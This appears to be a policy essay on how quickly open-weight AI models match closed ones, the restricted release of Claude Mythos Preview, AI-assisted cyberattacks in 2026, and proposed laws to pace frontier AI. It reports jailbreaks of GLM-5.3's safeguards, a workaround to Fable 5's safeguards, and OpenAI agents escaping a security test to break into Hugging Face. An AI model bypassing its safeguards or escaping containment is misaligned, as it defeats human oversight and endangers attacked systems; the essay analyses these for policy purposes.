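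Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It scored 151.6, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). On scores alone, it had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro. But its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. If Kimi K2.6 instead counts as matching any closed model that is not significantly better, it could match Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model, which shortens the lag.

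Epoch AI found that the average gap would be six months if it required the open-weight model to score higher. The remaining month or so of the difference is unsurprising, because closed models improve in jumps rather than by a steady 14 points a year. The eight points are also uncertain, with a range of seven to 11, or six to nine months at the average pace.

The 5% rule makes sense for someone who wants to avoid declaring a gap that may be noise. But under it, less precise tests make more closed models look matched, which makes the lag look shorter. For planning how long an ability will stay out of public reach, six or seven months is the better estimate from Epoch AI's data for early 2026.

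### Longer lags on unfamiliar tests

Epoch AI thinks even its own estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen, possibly because open-weight developers work harder to improve scores on public tests. Closed developers also sometimes withhold their best models, which Epoch AI then cannot score.

A 2026 comparison across 17 tests found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure may be slightly too high, because outside companies often ran the open-weight models for those tests, sometimes with small technical faults. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports an earlier long lag on *WeirdML*, a private test of unusual programming problems, where open models needed more than a year to match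 GPT-4. Most people give models tasks that are in no public test, so the private results are probably closer to their experience.

Even two general indexes can differ widely on how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses scores from the company Artificial Analysis and records the widest gap in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind closed models. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3 scored about the same as closed models from September 2024, three months earlier. By June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis scores.

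In other tests, the lag depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, reports a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow photographs of furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found similar variation within a single subject, hacking. AISI ran GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks against computer networks.

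On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In one long simulation, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI considers the long simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model that can hack might still stall if it can't keep a plan going. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which may have made the gap look slightly larger than it was.

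Barry estimated a slightly longer lag for Epoch AI that October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 on a cybersecurity-only version of the index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

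Barry's estimate looks longer than AISI's partly because it counts back from October, while AISI's counts from release to release. Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing GLM-5.3 as an open model on 21 August, about four months after GPT-5.5 came out, so the two estimates are closer than their headline figures suggest. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap "has broadly held". Kimi's weights came out in November, about five months after the Anthropic model it matched on three new simulations.

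### How quickly does training get cheaper?

Clark used the falling cost of training GPT-2 to argue that nobody can keep a capability scarce for long. He started from a public estimate that training the model cost $50,000 in 2019 and doubled it to $100,000 to be cautious. For 2024 he calculated $250, which he also doubled, to $500. That 200-fold fall is about 7.6 halvings in 60 months, or one roughly every eight months.

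Later reproductions of GPT-2 show how far training costs fell only if they reproduce the same model. The $20 figure that Willison gave in 2024 comes from a training run by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who reproduced the small version with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released on the first day. Part of the difference between that $20 and the $50,000 for the full model comes from training a much smaller model, so the 2,500-fold ratio overstates how much cheaper training became.

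Karpathy trained a model the size of the full GPT-2 in July 2024 for $672. That is about 74 times less than $50,000, so the cost halved every ten to eleven months. By January 2026 he could match the full GPT-2's score on a set of tests for about $73, which shortens the average halving time to about nine months. Clark's rate was therefore slightly too fast, but his argument doesn't depend on the difference. By Cottier's figures, the cost fell from $12 million for GPT-3 to $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later, which is also a halving every eight or nine months.

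Clark concluded that you cannot control a technology that becomes a hundred times cheaper in five years. The argument is persuasive for any fixed level of ability over several years. By 2024 no restriction on GPT-2 could have held, because a hobbyist could train it. But regulators mostly worry about the newest models, and falling costs do not explain how open-weight developers match those within months, since at Clark's rate training gets only about 40% cheaper in six months.

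The open-weight developers must therefore be spending large sums themselves, using computing more efficiently, or learning from the leaders' models. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that efficiency matters a lot. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, with about one eighty-sixth of the computing. The computing figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but estimation error alone can't explain so large a difference. Kimi K2.5 also falls below the European Union's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A rule based on computing can thus miss an open-weight model that is as capable as a closed model it covers.

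Running a model has also become cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes research finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A one-year lag is much longer than those above, but nobody can cut off access for someone who runs a model at home.

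### Who builds and publishes the models now?

The proposals of 2019 to 2022 were written mostly for people who knew each other. OpenAI could call Leahy about his replication of GPT-2, and Partnership on AI could invite the main laboratories and conferences to a meeting. Since then, the most influential publishers of model weights have included volunteers, start-ups and companies on three continents.

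| Developer | Weights it published | What it has done since |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, volunteers | GPT-J (2021), GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | Stayed open, but no longer competes with the best models |
| Stability AI, Britain | Stable Diffusion (2022) | Still publishes weights, but charges larger businesses |
| Meta, United States | OPT-175B (2022), Llama models (2023 to 2025) | Offered Muse Spark only through hosted access (2026) |
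| Mistral, France | Mistral 7B (2023) and many others | Keeps some models closed, such as Medium 3 (2025) |
| Alibaba, China | Qwen models (since 2023) | Keeps some of its best closed, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus (2026) |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, China | R1, Kimi and GLM models | Still publish leading models |
| OpenAI, United States | GPT-2 (2019) | Published gpt-oss (2025), well below its best closed model |
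| Amazon, United States | Ergo (2026) | Leads American open-weight models |

Leahy helped found EleutherAI in 2020, a year after he agreed to keep his copy of GPT-2 private. The group showed that volunteers could train useful models and give them away, but it could not keep up as costs rose. Cottier was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, only companies with more than $10 million, or partnerships that included one, had built a comparable model. Universities and volunteers had been important in the arguments over GPT-2, but they no longer decided when the public got the best weights.

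Stability AI, a start-up with money to rent computers, released a powerful image generator that people could run on their own machines, as EleutherAI had attempted to do for text. It didn't need OpenAI's or Google's approval. Mistral, whose founders came from Meta and DeepMind, released its first model in September 2023, a few months after the company started, with little more than a download link. In both cases, a new company with a few experienced people was enough to get around the established laboratories' restraint.

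For about two years Meta mattered most to the spread of capabilities. It could afford to train models of GPT-4's class and didn't need to sell access to them. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued publicly that open models were the way forward. But its next generation disappointed, with Llama 4 Maverick scoring 133.5 on Epoch AI's index in April 2025, below a DeepSeek model that had come out two weeks earlier. A year later Meta released Muse Spark without publishing its weights, and it scored higher than any open-weight model of the time.

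Meta's change shows that one company's restraint now achieves little. The lag did not return to the 16 months of the GPT-4 period, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were already publishing better models than Meta's. One of their reasons is probably to win customers abroad who would not send their data to servers in China but will run a Chinese model on their own servers. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in October 2026 and published the weights in November. This looks like a staged release, though Moonshot may only have wanted a few weeks of sales before other companies could host the model.

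Bommasani and colleagues were right in 2021 that the cost of building the best models would keep rising. They were wrong that the gap between private and open models would probably stay large or grow, at least when measured in months. They also underestimated start-ups. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot all became leading developers, though they needed large investors or a rich parent company. Cottier's 2022 forecast has held up better. Cottier was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models, and all three soon did. The gap shrank anyway, which suggests that their secrecy was no longer the main thing holding others back.

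Wider membership of voluntary agreements has not solved the problem either. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Two years later it published GLM-5.3, a model that can build working cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found the model's safeguards easy to bypass. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance from the open-weight models it tested.

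American rules alone would not lengthen the lag much, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Stopping the Chinese releases might not lengthen it much more. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, 175 days after Anthropic released a closed model with the same score. Raschka puts the Chinese and American leaders about three months apart, so if every Chinese developer had stopped publishing, the public would have been about six months behind the closed models instead of three. The difference might be larger in the long run, since American developers can also learn from the Chinese models.

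## Did holding back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 buy useful time?

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview almost five months before anyone could download a model nearly as capable. The defenders used the time to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, a more useful result than anyone got from the delay to GPT-2. But it is unclear how many of those flaws they fixed in time, and nobody knows how much worse the attacks of autumn 2026 would have been without the delay.

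### From restricted release to open weights

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as a model that could find software flaws and build working attacks on them by itself. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version |
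| 7 April | Glasswing partners get Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards, and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights |
| 17 September | CAISI, the US government's testing institute, publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its own analysis |

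Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when someone asks Fable 5 for risky help with hacking or biology, an older and weaker model usually answers instead. Anthropic's head of product management said the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Anthropic had also confidentially filed to go public about a week earlier, so it had a strong interest in selling its best model.

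Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable both new models for all users worldwide, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. The department cited a reported way around the safeguards and concerns about foreign access. Anthropic complied within hours but publicly disputed the order. By August, vetted organisations had access to Mythos 5, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

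Z.ai then carried out a short staged release of its own. It said it would wait two weeks to publish GLM-5.3's weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Until then, only selected security partners could use the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai chose a standard open-source licence, which permits almost any use. A Chinese competitor had now adopted the staged release that OpenAI had hoped to make normal in 2019, though two weeks is too short to repair much software.

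### How did the plan differ from GPT-2's?

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Sample texts and the staff's judgment | Specific flaws in widely used software, and test results |
| Who got early access | Four research institutions | Eleven named partners and over 40 other organisations |
| What they did with it | Studied bias, detection, propaganda and credibility | Looked for flaws in software they ran or maintained |
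| Condition for wider release | None at first, then a review before each larger version | Better safeguards, tried first on a less dangerous model |
| What the public got in the end | The full weights | Hosted access to a version with safeguards |

Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had survived 16 years in a widely used video library, although an automated testing tool had run the faulty line of code five million times. In a test on known Firefox flaws, Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. (SecureWorld's figure of attacks built "90 times faster" probably comes from this comparison, which measures successes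 and not speed.)

Outsiders can check a claim about a software flaw by testing whether the program has it. In 2019 they could only argue about whether fake news would persuade anyone. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI called the model a step up from earlier ones. But AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn pointed out on the technology site Digit. This is a serious limit, since the most important targets are usually the best defended.

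The early users of GPT-2 and Mythos Preview also had different reasons to take part. GPT-2's partners were academics studying a danger to other people that they could not reduce. Glasswing's partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which could fix the vulnerabilities they found and would suffer if they didn't. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

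Anthropic's condition for wider release was clearer than OpenAI's, but it was about Anthropic's safeguards, not how much software the partners had repaired. That makes sense if the safeguards work, because customers then can't use the public version for attacks. But as with GPT-2, another developer could publish a similar model at any time.

### How long was the head start?

Dario Amodei says Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, counting from February, when the company first had its Mythos-class models, to the general release in June (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”*). The early version that staff began using on 24 February was held back for 15 weeks. Organisations outside Anthropic had no access until 7 April, so the restricted release lasted only nine weeks.

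Amodei's count measures what Anthropic gave up by delaying. He was defending the company's record against a critic, and wrote that it had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Defenders' head start lasted from when they got the model until attackers could get a similar one. The June release may not have ended it, because Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking. The publication of GLM-5.3's weights more likely did.

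How close GLM-5.3 came to Anthropic's models depends on the test. The first three rows of the table give Z.ai's figures, as Baptista and Chen reported them. The last row gives Anthropic's figures, which Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, on known flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitBench, on turning flaws into attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
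| Attack-building tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |
| Working attacks in 410 attempts | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) |

The near-tie on CyberGym means little because the best models were already close to the highest achievable score in June, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). ExploitBench could still separate them, and GLM-5.3 scored clearly below Mythos 5 on it. Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, however, the difference was six successes in 410 attempts, which could easily be chance.

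Outside testers also found GLM-5.3 strong but not quite equal to Mythos Preview. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Mythos Preview had completed 29% of its runs on a similar Irregular test. If the scenarios were the same, GLM-5.3 did worse, because it never completed the other ten scenarios and so can't have completed more than 23% of its runs.

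If GLM-5.3 counts as comparable, the head start lasted from 7 April to late August, not quite five months. By a stricter standard, GLM-5.3 had not caught up even in October. It still scored just below GPT-5.5 on the cybersecurity index that Barry used, and Epoch AI considers GPT-5.5 much worse than Mythos Preview at building attacks. The next candidate is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, almost seven months after the Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview. A reasonable estimate is five to seven months, similar to the six months the public waited for a copy of GPT-2.

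That was a long delay by the standards of 2026, when open-weight models were improving very quickly. In June the best one was GLM-5.2, which was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Opus 4.6 could hardly ever build a working attack by itself. Little more than two months later, Z.ai published a model that could.

Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for the delay, because other developers could have ended it sooner. Within weeks of the April announcement, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By late June, OpenAI's more specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Mythos 5 on important tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI required organisations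 to register before they could use its best hacking model. If it had published the weights instead, Anthropic's restriction would have achieved almost nothing after that.

### What the defenders gained

By late May, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, including 271 in an early version of Firefox. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic cite the total as evidence that defenders got a head start.

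It is unclear how many of the 10,000 flaws have been fixed. That number matters more than the total, because finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone has confirmed it, written a repair, checked that the repair breaks nothing else and sent it out, and the users have installed it. If a model finds flaws faster than people can repair them, the list of known weaknesses grows, and that list would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

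Public records give some indirect evidence of repairs. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Software makers usually publish such a record when they have a fix ready, so they were probably repairing flaws much faster than before. But these figures don't show what share of the 10,000 was repaired, partly because some flaws are recorded long after they are discovered.

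The partners' accounts are favourable, with some reservations. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite human researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that a Cisco executive valued the speed and said the model helped experienced staff reduce false alarms. All of these companies got early access from Anthropic, which may have made them less critical.

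Fewer false alarms are an important benefit because volunteers maintain much of the world's shared software, and they were already receiving large numbers of AI-generated reports. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, was spending hours a day on such reports before Glasswing began.

### Were the model's abilities overstated?

Epoch AI's June review distinguished finding flaws from turning a known flaw into a working attack, two skills that the publicity had conflated. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of the second skill, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a margin of error from three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend.

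Some sceptics had reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI explains that they were often looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version the partners received was much stronger. Several of the tests were also too easy to show the difference.

The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. The large number of discoveries could reflect how much was spent on searching, since Anthropic was covering up to $100 million of the cost. AISLE, a start-up that sells a competing service, claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. In a test on curl, whose maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools already, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

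This result supports holding the model back but weakens Anthropic's account of what the partners gained. Mythos Preview was furthest ahead at building attacks, the skill criminals would most want. The partners might have done nearly as well at finding flaws with an older model and the same budget. Building attacks still helps defenders somewhat, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real and shows how urgently it needs fixing.

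Opinions outside Epoch AI were divided too. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the odds at 50/50, although he had helped raise the alarm. Simon Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it, but thought Anthropic's caution was probably justified this time.

### What happened after GLM-5.3?

Tests soon confirmed that GLM-5.3 could do real damage. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple methods that failed against Anthropic's protected models. Outside Anthropic, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*, 2026).

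The most worrying experiment came from Epoch AI. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 attack the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. It succeeded against all six for about $1,000 of computing each, using only information that was public at the time, and no provider's safeguards stopped it. Preparation brought the total to more than $100,000, however. The researchers spent a similar sum on Chrome without success, and they make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

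Mozilla, one of the most enthusiastic users of Mythos Preview, used its months of early access to remove hundreds of old flaws. Ament and colleagues reported another, previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Programmers keep changing a browser, which can introduce new flaws, and attackers can learn from any repair that becomes public before users receive it. A head start can therefore help defenders clear a backlog, but they also need to deliver repairs faster for as long as such models exist.

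So many software makers announced critical flaws that October that some people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) lists the software platform GitLab among the products affected and cites a report that emergency response teams were under strain. These announcements are ambiguous evidence of harm. A successful repair campaign would produce more of them, but attackers can also use them to find flaws.

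Reports of actual attacks are more worrying:

- **Britain:** On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.
- **Japan:** The privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the daily rate, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.
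- **United States:** On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

The timing of the rise fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August, but that doesn't show that the model caused it. Blanco, summarising Lambert, wrote that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Even without GLM-5.3, attackers could have bought resold access to closed models.

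The British agency also said in its report that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them. Attackers who get in through badly maintained systems don't need a model that can find a flaw nobody noticed for 27 years, so holding back Mythos Preview probably had little effect on attacks like these.

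The largest theft of the season is also a poor test. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a theft the FBI blamed on North Korea. The hackers had hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, but the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI. Lambert also warns against reading much into the case, because criminals were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before such models existed.

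Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had privately warned American officials that Mythos would make large-scale attacks much more likely that year. Attacks did become much more common, but most of the known ones seem to have relied on other models, so it is hard to credit the warning with being right about Mythos's role in the increase.

### Would an open release in April have been tolerable?

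Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, argued on 6 October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, he wrote, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of harm. He thought a leak in April would have caused more attacks, speeding up an existing problem rather than creating a new kind of disaster.

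Others had predicted much worse. In April Wiblin said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that it would let attackers find hidden flaws in nearly all the world's software, and that the result would be chaos. Anthropic warned that if such abilities spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

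By 30 October Lambert largely stood by his argument but was less comfortable with it, saying "I'm nervous about it" and that he was not a security expert. He now thought "fine" was the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software, at least for readers who had not expected a turbulent period. He also gave more credit to the people in AI safety who had predicted instability but not collapse. But he still thought that attackers must complete several hard steps after finding a flaw, and that people are good at muddling through.

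The weakness in Lambert's original argument is that GLM-5.3 appeared after defenders had been repairing software for almost five months. A leak in April would have given attackers a stronger model while the 10,000 flaws were still open. The quiet September supports Anthropic's decision if those repairs explain it, but the delay mattered much less if the reason was that criminals are slow to adopt new tools or that easier methods still work. The public record fits either explanation. It was also very early to judge, since the British agency dated the rise in attacks to September but reported it only in late November.

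The pessimists' predictions are no easier to test, because they were about attackers getting Mythos Preview before anyone had prepared for it. GLM-5.3 shows only that, after a round of repairs, attackers can have a somewhat weaker model for three months without a collapse.

A different objection is that Anthropic held the model back from the wrong people. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, worried more about an open model that criminals could already run without any company watching. While such models spread, most defenders couldn't use the best one. Anthropic's partners were mainly large companies and important software projects, so a hospital or a small town had to wait for the partners' fixes. Lawfare went further, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and arguing that governments should concentrate on security instead.

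Open models have helped some defenders directly. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replied that hospitals, unlike criminal gangs, can't change their methods in a week. That reply is persuasive for organisations with few technical staff, and for the same reason a head start is worth more to Microsoft than to a hospital.

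Lawfare's argument is right about the long run, since the restriction kept comparable abilities from the public for only five to seven months. But the restriction didn't have to be permanent to be useful. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. By that standard, the delay was useful if the partners fixed many flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited.

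Researchers could partly measure whether holding back Claude Mythos Preview gave the partners useful time by testing GLM-5.3 on their software from April 2026 and from late August, and counting how many more serious flaws it can exploit in the older versions. A large difference would mean the repairs had closed off attacks that were possible in April, though it wouldn't show how many of those attacks criminals would have carried out.

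## Do the proposals of 2026 rest on better assumptions?

The main proposals of 2026 rest on better assumptions about who has to comply and when the danger begins. Most would bind companies by law, and several would cover models that companies have not yet released. Their assumptions about diffusion are weaker, because American companies lead by only a few months and an American law could eliminate much of that lead.

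### What the proposals would require

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. According to Willison (2026), the letter had 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one.

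The letter appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the break-in shook even Sam Altman, who said afterward that companies might have to slow development to give society time to prepare. The prisoner's dilemma in the headline is that every company might prefer a general slowdown, but any company that slows down alone falls behind.

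Amodei called for a slower pace in September and outlined a law on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes five rules for companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess a model's risks each time they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
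- Embedded evaluators would have roughly the access that employees have.
- A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future models.
- The government could block the training or release of models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Anthropic has started following a milder version on its own. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable, and has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the 14-day wait could get longer.

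The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require licensed outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

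The department could not then block the model on its own authority. It would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the court would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but that the draft does not require it to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. Hashim does consider Anthropic's provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

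Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI such as California's SB 53. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a response to another framework, by Senator Maria Cantwell, supports the general idea because it considers a patchwork of state rules costly and confusing. But Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so a dangerous model might become harder to stop than it is now. After the backlash, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called this language "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

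The argument over open-weight models is mostly about indirect restrictions. Anthropic said in the summer that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but it wants the government to crack down on large-scale distillation. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten controls on exports to China, which would leave Chinese developers with less computing power. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, by contrast, encouraged open-weight release and left the decision to developers. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has opposed Amodei all year over China and open models.

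### Who, what and how fast

| Proposal | Who would have to comply | Danger, and when it begins | Lead it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Governments first, then companies in several countries | AI that automates AI research, inside the companies | No particular length, but the tools must be ready in time |
| Amodei's plan | Companies at or near the frontier, under US law | Misuse and loss of control, from the start of training | Long enough to survive repeated waits |
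| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, under US law | Catastrophic risk, with less on automated research | Long enough for evaluators to finish their work |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier developers, under US law | Three named dangers, some of which can begin inside the company | Long enough for evaluators to report and a court to rule |
| Crackdown on distillation | Companies that copy, many of them abroad | Abilities that others copy after release | Short now, but longer if copying gets harder |
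| Protection of open-weight release | Nobody | Whatever users do after release | None, if defenders can keep up |

The 2026 proposals reflect a lesson of the early ones, that voluntary restraint is not enough. OpenAI held back GPT-2 on its own and hoped other developers would follow. The employees who signed the July letter assume that their companies can't slow down alone, and Amodei wants a law that also binds Anthropic's competitors. That assumption is more realistic, but an American law would address only part of the problem because it wouldn't reach Moonshot or Z.ai, which publish some of the best open-weight models.

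Supporters of an American slowdown reply that it would slow Chinese companies too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies collected millions of exchanges with Claude gives this argument some support. But Moonshot has matched an American model with a small fraction of the computing, so copying can't fully explain its progress. Nobody knows how much an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies.

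The assumption about when danger begins has improved the most. The early proposals mostly took effect at release, so they could not have protected Hugging Face from a model that OpenAI used only internally. Amodei's risk assessments would start with training. But the 60-day waiting period after training would probably not have prevented that break-in, because it restricts only research that makes future models more capable. OpenAI's agents escaped during a security test, and nobody wants to ban such tests during that period. Better isolation of test environments would have helped more, and a risk assessment is useful here only if somebody checks that isolation.

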